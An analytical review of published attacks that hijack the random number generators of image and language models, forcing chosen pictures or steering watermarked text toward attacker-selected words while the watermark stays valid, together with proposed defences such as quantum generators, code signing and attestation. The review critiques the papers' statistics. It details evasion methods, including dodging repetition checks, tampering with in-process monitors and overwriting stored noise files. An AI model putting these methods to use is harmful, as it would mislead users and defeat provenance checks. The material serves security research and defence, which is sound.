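- Users often invert at low guidance and generate at high guidance, but the mismatch spoils the copy. Zeng and colleagues found much larger errors with scales of 1 and 7 than with 7 for both. Their own remedy lowers the guidance at difficult steps, then uses the same lowered values during generation. An attacker who controls only the noise can't change the victim's guidance scale.
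- Exact inversion needs a different sampler, because, as *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (2026) points out, DDIM is not algebraically reversible. The sampler in *EDICT* (2022) keeps two linked versions of the image and updates each with the help of the other, so that every step can run backwards exactly. The victim would have to use this sampler too.
- Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, recovered both the noise and a suitable prompt from a picture, in about 19 seconds. Their copies had an SSIM of 0.62 to 0.67 on three models and three sets of images. Methods that recovered only the prompt scored at most 0.32. In an attack, however, the victim chooses the prompt.

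The attacker could also optimise the noise. They would repeatedly generate an image, measure its difference from the target, calculate how each entry of the noise affected that difference and adjust the entries. *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* describes a method called D-Flow that does this with a related kind of image model. D-Flow has to trace the effect through the entire generation process and start again for each target. This takes a lot of computation and memory, but an attacker who needs only one picture can do it in advance.

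All the inversion experiments used prompts that fitted the picture. An attacker who wants a logo to appear when the user asks for a cat has a harder task, because guidance pushes the image towards a cat at every step. Nobody in these studies measured how closely the result would match the attacker's image. A convincing test of DiffusionHijack's broader claim would pair pictures that the model had not made with unrelated prompts, and report how closely the forced images matched those pictures.

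As with text, an attacker whose code runs in the program could simply overwrite the finished output. Replacing the noise makes more sense if the attacker wants an image the model really generated, for instance to discredit its developer.

### What repeated pictures give away

You et al. call their attack inherently undetectable by existing model audits and content moderation. Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal it, but an ordinary user could notice its effects. People often generate several versions of a picture and pick the best one, and under the attack the fixed tensor makes every attempt with the same prompt give the same picture, even with a new seed. In one of the researchers' examples, three separate requests for a cat on a windowsill produced three identical pictures.

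The repetition is less obvious if the prompt changes each time, because only the layout carries over. A program that records the initial noise would still detect it easily. Two independent tensors with 16,384 entries have a correlation of about ±0.008, so even 0.05 would be suspicious, and a fixed tensor gives exactly 1. NIST describes a similar repetition test for hardware noise sources, which detects when a faulty source is stuck on one value, and the generator then shuts down.

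An attacker can avoid exact repeats by adding a little random noise to the saved tensor. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues found that a copy of the noise has to be quite accurate to preserve an image, so the altered tensors would still be strongly correlated. Using the saved tensor only once, or only for a certain prompt, hides the attack better because it leaves nothing to compare.

The seeded generator may also be harder to notice if the malicious code sets the seed only once, when the program starts. Each picture in that session then gets different noise, and the attacker can still calculate all of it. The pictures repeat only after a restart, and only if the user enters the same prompts in the same order. You and colleagues got identical images in every run, so they must have reset the generator each time.

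Noise from inversion can look unusual even if it never repeats. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) compared it with ordinary noise by averaging the 20 strongest correlations within small patches. For SDXL, the average was 0.155 for inverted noise and 0.036 for ordinary noise. The inverted noise also varied less where the picture was plain, such as in the sky. A defender could test for these patterns, but an attacker could remove most of them by replacing the first inversion steps with the normal procedure for adding noise. When Staniszewski and colleagues did this, the copies remained about as good.

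### Other kinds of model

You et al. tested only three versions of Stable Diffusion. They argue that the same attack would work on GANs, video models and any other model that takes its random numbers from a PRNG, but they haven't tried it. They name DALL·E 3 and Imagen, two closed image models, as subjects for future work.

The argument is strongest for plain GANs because they have no prompt for the attacker to guess. A video model also starts from random noise, but the attacker would need a larger tensor. It is an open question how much of a video's content and movement that tensor determines when the attacker doesn't know the prompt.

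Closed models are harder to attack. They run on the company's servers, so a malicious package on a user's computer wouldn't reach the random numbers. Even an attacker who got code onto those servers would need a copy of the model, or a great many requests to it, to learn which noise produces which picture.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a later test of the attack on any of these models. The group's later *Blind PRNG Hijacking* deals only with text and makes the more cautious claim that nobody can detect the attack from the content alone. Signed code and checks on the running program remain valid defences, and either could also expose a replaced noise function in an image program.

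## Steering watermarked text, May 2026

Many text watermarks use a PRNG to set a hidden pattern in a model's word choices, which a detector with the right key can measure. In *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, You, He and colleagues present an attack meant to fill watermarked text with words the attacker chooses while keeping the watermark valid. They call it SeedHijack, the name You and colleagues had already given their token attack.

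### Green lists and the z-score

The attack mainly targets the scheme introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before generating each token, the program hashes the previous token and uses the hash to seed a PRNG. The PRNG splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list. The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. According to *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023), providers commonly hash the last few tokens together with a secret key to keep the lists secret.

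Adding $\delta$ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 for $\delta=2$. If "sofa" and "roof" are green in the cat example, their combined probability rises from 35% to 80%. Adding $\delta$ makes little difference when one token is almost certain, so predictable text such as code carries a weaker watermark.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, $G$, among all $n$ tokens. Text written without the watermark should contain about $\gamma n$ of them, and the z-score measures the excess in standard deviations:

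$$z=\frac{G-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}.$$

One of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples has 36 tokens, of which 28 are green, with $\gamma=0.25$. Chance would give 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so $z$ is about 7.3 (they report 7.4). They treat a text as watermarked if $z$ is above 4, a threshold that only about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed.

Repetition can raise the score of text that has no watermark. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the name appears, and the test wrongly counts each occurrence as new evidence. Fernandez and colleagues found an unmarked, repetitive text with a score that should occur by chance only once in 10²¹ cases. Counting each repeated sequence once largely solves this, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) confirmed.

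### Two generators in one program

One random number generator makes the green list and another picks the token. In Hugging Face's *LLM_watermarking / watermark.py*, for instance, the watermark has its own generator object, which the program re-seeds from a hash of the recent tokens and the key.

An attacker who tampers with the list generator destroys the watermark, because the detector will compute different lists. If the attacker instead tampers with the sampler's random numbers, the lists stay the same and the model still raises the probability of green tokens, so the watermark can survive.

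In their abstract, You, He and colleagues say their attack biases the choice of the green list "without altering output tokens", but in their threat model the attacker controls only the sampler's random numbers. The abstract's description can't be right, because the purpose of the attack is to change which words appear.

Some watermarks do use a single generator for both jobs. In Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal, as described by Fernandez and colleagues, the key produces a uniform random number $r_j$ for each token, and the program picks the token with the largest $r_j^{1/p_j}$. This is the exponential trick with $-\ln r_j$ as the exponential number. An attacker who replaced all these numbers would erase the watermark.

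### How the attack favours chosen words

The attacker starts with a target set $T$ of tokens, such as brand names or slanted financial terms. After the watermark has adjusted the probabilities, the malicious code multiplies those of the targets by a boost factor $b$ and rescales:

$$\tilde p_v=\frac{\beta_v\,p_v}{\sum_u \beta_u\,p_u},\qquad \beta_v=b\ \text{ if } v\in T,\ \text{ otherwise } 1.$$

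The standard settings are $b=10$ and an activation rate of 0.3, so the code acts at only 30% of the steps. It also does nothing if no target reaches a minimum probability.

In blind mode, the attacker doesn't know the watermark's key and boosts every target. In aware mode, the attacker knows the key and boosts only the targets that are green at that step. The next table shows both modes on the cat example, where "sofa" and "roof" are green and the targets are "floor" and "roof".

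| | mat | sofa | floor | roof | Green tokens | Target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 35% | 20% |
| Watermark only | 15.5% | 68.5% | 4.6% | 11.4% | 80% | 16% |
| With blind attack | 6.3% | 28.0% | 19.0% | 46.7% | 75% | 66% |
| With aware attack | 7.6% | 33.8% | 2.3% | 56.3% | 90% | 59% |

The code reads the model's probabilities and changes them, which goes further than replacing random numbers. Even the earlier token attack did not do this. The code also starts the sampler from the fixed seed 42, but the seed does not contribute to the boost, because untampered random numbers applied to the altered probabilities would produce the targets just as often on average.

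A version that only changes random numbers is possible, though You, He and colleagues don't describe one. Under the exponential trick, dividing a token's exponential number by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its probability by 10. An attacker with generator access to a program such as vLLM could therefore carry out the blind attack without seeing any probabilities, if they skipped the minimum-probability check. Under inverse-transform sampling, the attacker would need sampler access. They could then draw a token using the boosted probabilities and return a number from that token's original interval.

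### The reported results

You, He and colleagues generated 2,000 tokens for each of three prompts about finance. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct and the original green-list scheme, the watermark alone gave a z-score of 22.99. The aware attack raised it by a factor of 2.42, to 55.61. Under the attack, 61.5% of the tokens were targets, compared with 22.1% in ordinary output.

The experiments also covered two models fine-tuned on medical text and two other watermarks, Unigram and DipMark. Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text, and DipMark adjusts the probabilities while preserving the model's distribution on average.

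| Watermark and model | z, blind | z, aware | Target rate, blind | Target rate, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Qwen2-7B | 26.29 | 55.61 | 0.587 | 0.615 |
| Green list, Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 40.37 | 42.42 | 0.657 | 0.440 |
| Green list, BioMistral-7B | 51.65 | 70.02 | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| Unigram, Qwen2-7B | 66.12 | 71.69 | 0.868 | 0.811 |
| DipMark, Qwen2-7B | 23.26 | 40.16 | 0.595 | 0.533 |

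In four of the five rows, the aware attack produced fewer targets than the blind one, as in the cat example, because it boosts fewer tokens.

The lower four rows of the table don't show how much the attack amplified the watermark, because the researchers compared every score with 22.99, the baseline for Qwen2-7B and the original scheme. A high score in those rows may only mean that the other watermark or model scores higher even without the attack.

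The paper also never lists the target set. Since targets made up more than a fifth of ordinary output, the set must have included very common tokens. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the attack could insert a rarely mentioned brand into a text.

### Settings that do not fit the scores

The z-score reaches its maximum, $\sqrt{n(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$, when every token is green. With the stated $\gamma=0.5$, this is $\sqrt n$, or 44.7 for 2,000 tokens. Three of the six scores for the original scheme are higher than 44.7.

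Pooling the three prompts into one text of 6,000 tokens would raise the limit to 77.5. But You, He and colleagues also report the share of green tokens for two runs, the aware attack and a repeat of it with a QRNG, and these shares rule pooling out:

| Assumption | z for 78.9% green (reported: 55.61) | z for 46.0% green (reported: 21.65) |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.5$, 2,000 tokens | 25.8 | −3.6 |
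| $\gamma=0.5$, 6,000 tokens | 44.8 | −6.2 |
| $\gamma=0.25$, 2,000 tokens | 55.7 | 21.7 |

The researchers almost certainly used $\gamma=0.25$ but reported a different value. A copy of the scheme's official instructions on Ecosyste.ms lists 0.25 as the recommended default. With this value, the scores are possible, and they are averages for single texts.

The activation rate doesn't fit the results either. If the code acts at 30% of the steps and produces a target every time, and the other steps keep their usual 22.1% rate, the total is 45.5%. The reported 61.5% would require the model to produce targets about twice as often as usual at the other steps. This could happen if the inserted words pulled the text towards the same vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that the main results came from stronger settings. One passage in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* attributes results in the main table to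 a boost of 50 and an activation rate of 0.7, although the table gives 10 and 0.3.

The same confusion affects the blind attack's survival, which is the z-score with the attack divided by the z-score without it. For the standard settings, survival is 0.125 in the paper's text but 1.143 in two tables. At 0.125, the z-score would be about 2.8, too low for the output to count as watermarked, and the blind attack would fail the researchers' requirement that the watermark survive. They attribute such deviations to chance, but a fall from 22 to below 3 is far too large to be chance.

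### The independence argument

According to You, He and colleagues, the attack leaves the watermark intact because the target set and the green list are independent. The attacker chooses targets by their meaning, and the key determines the green tokens pseudorandomly, so a fraction $\gamma$ of the targets should be green whatever the attacker chooses. This reasoning about the green fraction is correct for blind mode.

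The paper's conclusions from this result are wrong. It says the share of green tokens stays at $\gamma$, as in honest watermarked text, but a text with that share has a z-score of 0. At $\gamma=0.25$, the paper's own baseline z-score of 22.99 corresponds to 47% green tokens. The paper also argues that the watermark and the attack can't interfere because one changes logits and the other probabilities. But multiplying a probability by 10 is the same as adding 2.3 to the logit, so the attack is the same kind of change as the watermark and slightly stronger. The z-score rises in aware mode because the boosted tokens are green by definition, not because the watermark and the attack are independent.

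Boosting words chosen without the key should leave the share of green tokens roughly unchanged on average over many keys. But Unigram uses a single list, so a small set of target words could happen to be mostly green or mostly red.

The experiments don't support even the modest claim very well. You, He and colleagues ran the blind attack on Qwen2-7B at five watermark strengths:

| $\delta$ | z, watermark only | z, blind attack | Target rate |
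|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 11.67 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 8.59 | 29.08 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 21.48 | 26.29 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 55.56 | 70.26 | 0.763 |
| 8 | 76.46 | 77.03 | 0.664 |

At the two weakest settings, the attack more than tripled the watermark's score, although it was supposed to leave the watermark alone. The researchers instead cite a correlation of 0.577 between $\delta$ and the target rate (p = 0.309) and treat the lack of significance as confirmation of independence. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship. The correlation also measures whether a stronger watermark hinders the attack, not how the attack affects the watermark.

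Repetition may explain some of the inflated scores. If the share of green tokens is constant, a text four times as long should have twice the z-score. In aware mode, the score rose from 17.26 at 500 tokens to 55.61 at 2,000, more than three times as high. At $\gamma=0.25$, the green share therefore grew from 58% to 79%, which could happen if the model began repeating green phrases. The researchers don't report whether their detector skipped repeated sequences.

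### The six detectors

You, He and colleagues call the attack undetectable from the text because it triggered none of six statistical tests. The tests compare the attacked text with ordinary watermarked text:

| Test | Alarm above | Aware attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the chosen tokens (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.15 | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| Difference between distributions (KL divergence) | 0.774 | 0.223 | 0.082 |
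| Perplexity | 2.0 | 1.064 | 0.845 |
| Entropy | 2.0 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 0.30 | 0.254 | 0.265 |
| Log-likelihood | 2.0 | 1.111 | 0.774 |

According to the paper's text, the aware attack in this test raised the z-score only from 22.03 to 25.55, but the table lists the 2.42-fold amplification from the main experiment beside the detector readings. So there is no clear evidence that output with the much higher score, or with 61.5% target tokens, would pass the same tests.

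The researchers state that no reading exceeded 56% of its threshold, but repetition reached 85% of its threshold in aware mode and 88% in blind mode. The three other attacks they tried for comparison had repetition scores of at most 0.042. The readings for those attacks are also hard to interpret, because the perplexity score for one that edits tokens is 5.055 in the table and about 5 million in the text.

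Perplexity and log-likelihood also measure nearly the same thing, so the six tests amount to about five. None of them is described as counting particular words, although the attack's most obvious effect is that the target words appear nearly three times as often. A provider could also flag watermarks that are too strong. Across four runs with the same model and settings, the ordinary z-score was between 21.48 and 22.99, so a score of 55.61 would stand out.

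### What a valid watermark proves

If the attack works, the detector still correctly attributes the text to the provider's system. But the watermark doesn't show that the system was working as the provider intended, or that nobody influenced its output.

You, He and colleagues warn that rules which accept a detected watermark as proof of provenance are open to this kind of misuse. Such rules matter more now because Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that its own watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, also from Anthropic, adds that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that the content may have changed after Claude processed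 it. A hijacked sampler, by contrast, would change the text before it left the provider's servers.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that You, He and colleagues did not test. SynthID-Text uses the key and the preceding tokens to run a kind of tournament between possible next tokens. One common implementation still draws the final token at random from the adjusted probabilities, and an attacker could exploit that draw. Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that SynthID-Text leaves out the watermark when a context recurs, so repetition should not inflate the score in the same way. Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, and an attacker would first have to get code onto the servers that run Claude.

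Editing a finished text is much easier, because the attacker needs one answer from the model and no access to its software. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, had already shown that a few changes can make a watermarked text false while its watermark remains valid, which they call piggyback spoofing. In one example, they changed Alan Turing's year of birth from 1912 to 1950, along with other details, and the watermark's z-score stayed at 5.98. They then had GPT-4 falsify watermarked texts by changing fewer than three words in each. About 94% of the results still scored above 4, and in a manual check of 100, 92 were fluent and wrong.

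This weakens You, He and colleagues' claim to have overcome a long-standing trade-off between stealth and preserving the watermark. They cite Pang and colleagues but do not include piggyback spoofing in their comparison. Pang and colleagues did not run the same six tests, so the two attacks have not been compared for stealth.

Altering the text during generation should get past defences against later edits. One such defence, from *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), puts two signals into each token. The first depends only on the token just before it and survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so a single change disrupts it from that point on. A text with the first signal but not the second has probably been edited. This method caught 89.5% to 100% of edited texts with a false-alarm rate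 of 1%, while four ordinary watermarks caught at most 23.1%. With a hijacked sampler, however, the program would compute both signals from text that already contained the attacker's words, and the detector would presumably report the text as intact. A digital signature, which Pang and colleagues suggest as a safeguard, has the same weakness if the provider signs whatever the sampler returns.

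## Replacing the source of random numbers as a defence

The papers on SeedHijack, DiffusionHijack and the watermark attack all recommend taking the random numbers from a quantum random number generator (QRNG), a hardware device that derives them from quantum measurements. In their tests, the attacks then lost most or all of their effect. But none of the tests compared the QRNG with an ordinary secure generator connected in the same way, so the improvement may have had little to do with quantum physics.

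### How the quantum generator works

The token and image tests used the QRNG600, a card that plugs into a computer's PCIe slot. According to You, Yang and colleagues, it measures vacuum fluctuations, the random variations that a light field has even in complete darkness. The method, optical homodyne detection, combines a laser beam with this dark field and splits the result between two detectors. Subtracting one detector's signal from the other's cancels most of the laser's noise and leaves a signal proportional to the fluctuation. Quantum theory predicts only the distribution of these measurements, a bell curve, so nobody can calculate the next one from earlier ones.

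The raw signal also contains electronic noise, which an attacker might be able to predict in part. To remove it, the system multiplies blocks of raw bits by a Toeplitz matrix, a grid of zeros and ones in which each diagonal holds a single repeated value. It keeps only the remainders after division by 2. Suppose the raw bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&1\\1&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

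The top row gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and the bottom row gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, which leaves 0. This reduces the four raw bits to two. If the designers have correctly estimated how much of the raw signal is quantum noise, almost nothing predictable remains in the shortened output.

The card produces 600 million bits per second, but in both tests the program took its random numbers from a 400-megabyte file of 50 million numbers that the researchers had recorded from the card.

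How long such a file lasts depends on the sampler. Inverse-transform sampling uses one number per token, so the file is enough for 50 million tokens. vLLM's standard routine uses one number for each vocabulary entry at every step, so with the 151,936 entries of Qwen3 8B the file would run out after 329 tokens. For image generation, the file could supply the initial noise for about 3,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels.

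Reading directly from the card wouldn't solve this, because at 32 bits per number it could supply about 123 tokens per second, shared among all users of the server. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* mentions cards that cost less than $2,000 and deliver more than 4 million bits per second. At 4 million bits per second, a single token would take over a second. An operator could use the QRNG to seed a CSPRNG, which would produce most of the numbers, but the unpredictability of those numbers would also depend on the CSPRNG.

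### The token test

You, Yang and colleagues ran SeedHijack 100 times against the ordinary generator and 100 times against a sampler that read from the QRNG file. The attack forced its text every time with the ordinary generator and never with the file. The defence cost little on average but slowed some tokens considerably:

| Measure | Change with the QRNG file |
|---|---|
| Median time per token | +0.6% (from 12.58 to 12.65 ms) |
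| Mean time per token | +3.1% |
| 95th-percentile time per token | +59.4% (to 21.30 ms) |
| Memory | +7.7 MB |

An answer consists of many tokens, so its total time depends on the mean time per token, not the median, which the researchers emphasise. They attribute the slow tokens to page faults, short pauses in which the operating system fetches another part of the file. They expect locking the file in memory to prevent these pauses, but they did not test this, and locking the whole file would take 400 megabytes instead of 7.7.

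They also state that the attack's success rate fell to about $1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, that would be 0.002%. But their own proof shows that with an honest random number, the target token appears with its natural probability. In the cat example, an attacker who wanted "mat" would still get it half the time. Zero successes in 100 trials can't show which rate is correct, since a true rate of up to about 3% would also fit that result.

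SeedHijack overwrites the sampler's random number, so it doesn't matter how unpredictable the original number was. The attack can fail only if the sampler stops using the number that the malicious code returns. It failed against the defended program because the sampler read its numbers from a file instead of relying on the altered function. Numbers from a CSPRNG should have worked equally well if they had also bypassed that function. Even MT19937 with the seed 42 should have stopped the forced tokens, as long as it ran in a separate function that the malicious code left alone.

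The researchers' formal proof doesn't address this. It shows that the quantum number $U_Q$ shares no information with anything the attacker knows, $E$:

$$I(U_Q;E)=0.$$

This rules out prediction. It says nothing about an attacker who throws $U_Q$ away and gives the sampler a different number.

### The image test

The image defence makes the change of route explicit. You, Zheng and colleagues take uniform numbers $u_i$ from the QRNG file and convert each to a normally distributed one with

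$$z_i=\Phi^{-1}(u_i).$$

They arrange the results into a tensor and pass it to the Diffusers library through a setting that lets users supply their own initial noise. The library then does not need to call its random number function for the initial noise, so the attacker's changes to that function do not affect this tensor.

The similarity between images returned to about its usual level:

| Model | $\eta$ | SSIM under attack | SSIM with QRNG | SSIM without attack |
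|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| SDXL | 0 | 1.000 | 0.402 | 0.400 |

The averages are close, but the standard deviations differ. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 at $\eta=0$, the standard deviation was 0.133 with the QRNG and 0.072 without the attack. Two sources of normally distributed noise should give the same standard deviation, so the researchers may have compared the images differently in the two conditions.

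Supplying the initial noise from a CSPRNG through the same setting should also have brought the similarity back to normal, because any fresh tensor is practically certain to differ from the attacker's. The researchers did not test a CSPRNG, but they write that the operating system's entropy and random numbers from the processor would be immune to both versions of their attack, which largely supports this reasoning.

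With $\eta$ above 0, the defence replaces only the initial noise, while the sampler still draws fresh noise at every step. According to the paper's description, those later draws come from the library's own function, which the attacker controls, so a complete defence would have to supply the noise for every step. If the researchers left the malicious generator running, the results at $\eta=0.2$ and $\eta=0.5$ suggest that knowing or fixing the later noise isn't enough to copy a picture. The results don't cover $\eta=1$, where the added noise is stronger, or an attacker who returns a carefully chosen pattern instead of ordinary noise.

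The attacker could also adapt by swapping the user's tensor, since malicious code that can replace the noise function can usually replace the function that receives the tensor. None of the tests used attacks that tried to get around the defence.

### Numbers stored in a file

Storing the numbers beforehand weakens the main argument for a QRNG. You, Zheng and colleagues prove that the quantum tensor has zero probability of matching one the attacker prepared earlier, because quantum measurements are independent of all information the attacker has. This is true at the moment of measurement, but once the numbers are in a file, an attacker who can read it and knows the program's current position in it also knows the noise for the next 3,000 images. Malicious code in the same process could look up that position.

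An attacker who can write to the file has even more control. Overwriting 16,384 consecutive numbers, or about 131 kilobytes, would fix the initial noise of one image. For text, eight bytes determine the random number for one token. An attacker who has read the token probabilities could repeat the original attack without changing the random number function, by writing a number that selects "roof" into the program's copy of the file just before the sampler reads it.

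Reusing numbers is another risk. The token sampler reads the file in a loop and relies on a background process to refill it, so it would reuse numbers if the refill failed. It would also reuse them if the program restarted from the beginning of an old file. Operators could reduce these risks by keeping the numbers in a separate process, erasing each one after use and stopping the service when the supply ran out.

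### The watermark test

You, He and colleagues repeated the aware attack, in which the attacker knows the watermark's key, after replacing the sampler's pseudorandom number generator with a quantum one. The z-score fell from 55.61 to 21.65, close to the 22.67 they reported for watermarked text without an attack.

| Measure | Attack with PRNG | Attack with QRNG | Without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
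| Watermark z-score | 55.61 | 21.65 | 22.67 |
| Share of green tokens | 78.9% | 46.0% | not reported |
| Share of target tokens | 61.5% | 37.0% | 22.1% |

With the QRNG, target tokens were still 67% more common than in clean text, and about 38% of the increase caused by the attack remained (bottom row). This contradicts the researchers' claim that the QRNG fully neutralised the attack. They attribute the remaining targets to the natural frequency of financial words, but their clean rate of 22.1% already measures that frequency. A better comparison would be watermarked text generated with the QRNG and no attack, which they don't report.

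They also call the 46.0% share of green tokens indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, which doesn't fit a z-score of 21.65. The scores imply that the green list is a quarter of the vocabulary, so chance would give 25%. A share of 46.0% is normal for this watermark, so the watermark returned to its usual strength.

It is harder to explain why the QRNG helped at all, because the sampler's random numbers play no part in making the green list. The researchers say the attacker could no longer match the boosted words to that list. But an attacker with the key can still compute the list, boost the green targets and let the QRNG choose from the altered probabilities. In the published algorithm, the random source also decides whether the boost acts at a given step, but a QRNG would trigger it at 30% of the steps on average, just as an uncompromised PRNG would.

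If the boosting code had run unchanged, the z-score should therefore have stayed near 55 on average. Either the defended version changed more than the random source, or the original score depended heavily on the one fixed seed. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also claim that the defence works equally well against the blind attack, which doesn't use the green list, but they don't report testing this.

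For deployment, they recommend connecting the QRNG to the part of the program that seeds the watermark, which adds to the confusion. If the QRNG generated the green lists, the detector could not recompute them, and the watermark would be useless. The z-score of 21.65 shows that the lists in the experiment still came from the key.

### What a separate device protects

You, Yang and colleagues accept that a CSPRNG stops an attacker who can only watch its outputs. In a supply-chain attack, however, malicious code can replace the call to the CSPRNG and return any number, however strong the algorithm is. They argue that a QRNG has its own trust boundary because its numbers come from a physical process on a separate card. An attacker would have to tamper with the hardware or its driver, which they consider much harder than changing a software library.

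A QRNG card is a reasonable way to protect the origin of the numbers, because malicious code in the inference program can't alter a measurement inside the card. But each number still has to pass through a driver, a library and the sampler's code before it selects a token. An attacker can replace a call to the QRNG just as easily as a call to a CSPRNG. The card would protect the whole path only if the sampler also ran behind the card's hardware boundary, or if the sampler could check that each number came from the card.

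The operating system already isolates its random number generator from ordinary programs by running it in the kernel, the central part that controls the hardware. A malicious Python package without administrator rights can replace the function that requests random numbers from the kernel, but can't change how the kernel generates them. A quantum random number generator (QRNG) card therefore offers little extra protection against this type of attacker.

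The separate card also requires trust in its manufacturer. You, Zheng and colleagues say that dedicated QRNGs avoid the trust that processor-based generators require, but a buyer can't see whether a sealed card measures the vacuum or runs a PRNG with a seed the manufacturer knows. Physicists can use Bell tests on separated quantum systems to certify some generators without trusting their inner workings. The token paper and the watermark paper both cite this research, but a single card that measures vacuum fluctuations does not perform a Bell test.

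The researchers propose continuous statistical testing as a further safeguard. Such tests can reveal a broken card, but a PRNG with a known seed passes them too. Prabhu and colleagues therefore distinguish NIST's SP 800-22 suite, which tests only the output, from its SP 800-90 standards, which also set requirements for the entropy source and seeding. The token paper's own check shows how little such a test can establish. A chi-square test on a million QRNG numbers gave a p-value above 0.99. The researchers present this as confirmation that the numbers are uniform, but a perfect source would produce such even counts in only about one test in a hundred.

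### Cheaper sources of unpredictable numbers

A CSPRNG with a long, secret seed provides most of the protection against observers that a QRNG offers, without special hardware. It stops both seed searches and state recovery. Alich and colleagues recommend using a CSPRNG wherever software needs random numbers, because applications that seemed harmless have often turned out to have security requirements. For image generation, the extra time is negligible.

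A cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (CSPRNG) still repeats its output when given the same seed, so it can't stop an attacker who chooses the seed. An attacker who can read the program's memory can also copy the generator's state and compute every later number.

Taking numbers directly from the operating system removes the user's control of the seed, so nobody can fix it in a shared script. Recovering the noise behind one output also doesn't help to predict the next. But these numbers usually come from a CSPRNG too, and its seeding can fail. According to Prabhu and colleagues, attackers have recovered cryptographic keys from systems that had collected too little randomness when they started up. This shortage is less likely on an inference server that has been running for hours than on a virtual machine that has just started. You, Zheng and colleagues also cite research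 showing that attackers could recover the state of such generators under certain conditions.

Modern processors also have instructions that return random numbers. Intel's RDSEED uses physical noise inside the chip and is meant for seeding other generators, while RDRAND returns the output of a CSPRNG that the chip seeds from the same source. A program that uses these instructions directly doesn't depend on the kernel's entropy pool or on a random number library. An attacker would have to alter the compiled code that contains the instruction or intercept the result. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as anyone who runs a model on that chip already does.

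None of these sources prevents selection. A person who controls the program can run it 300 times with perfect quantum randomness and publish only the answer they like. Without a seed, they can't make another user's computer produce the same answer, but they can still mislead people about how the model usually behaves.

Unpredictable numbers also make it harder to repeat an output. A program could save the noise itself, though Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues note that current image programs don't offer this. Saved numbers need the same protection as a secret seed for as long as anyone wants to keep the prompt or later outputs private.

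### Protecting the code that delivers the numbers

If malicious code supplies the random numbers, the most direct defence is to keep that code out of the program. Developers already have tools for this, though none of the three attack papers tested them.

With code signing, a publisher attaches a digital signature to a package, and the installer rejects the package if anyone has changed it since. Prabhu and colleagues name two systems that can protect machine-learning libraries from malicious changes: Sigstore, which helps developers sign and verify software, and in-toto, which records who carried out each step in producing it. A valid signature doesn't mean the code is safe. A library with a 32-bit seed is just as weak when its developers have signed it, and a user who installs an attacker's similarly named package may get one that the attacker has validly signed.

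Reproducible builds can reveal a backdoor added between the source code and the finished package. Several people compile the same source independently and check that they get identical files. If an intruder adds the backdoor on the company's build server, as happened with SolarWinds, an independent build from the clean source will not match. The check will miss a backdoor that is already in the source package, because every build will contain it. You, He and colleagues argue that neither signing nor reproducible builds can stop a backdoor that is present when the developers build the software, but this is too pessimistic about backdoors added on the build server.

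Both methods check files, but attacks on random numbers can happen entirely in memory. A script from a model repository can replace PyTorch's noise function after the program starts, just as RNGGuard replaces functions for defence. PyTorch's files remain unchanged, so their signatures stay valid. To catch this, the operator would have to check every script the program runs, including the small ones that come with a model.

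Run-time attestation checks software on the machine that runs it. A security chip or a protected area of the processor records a hash of each program as it loads and signs the record. A customer or auditor can then compare the record with the hashes of approved software. This would reveal an altered library or an unapproved script, but not a function that changed after loading, unless the system also prevented or recorded such changes. Monitoring how a program calls its random number generator, as You, He and colleagues suggest, might detect such a change, but an attacker who could alter the function could also tamper with a monitor inside the same process.

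Operators can check an output by replaying the sampling from a recorded seed, but they cannot do this if the random numbers came from a quantum random number generator (QRNG) and were not recorded.

The table compares these defences for the four levels of access. Entries marked "tested" come from the experiments of May 2026, and those marked "inferred" follow from how the defence works.

| Defence | Observer access | Seed access | Generator access | Sampler access |
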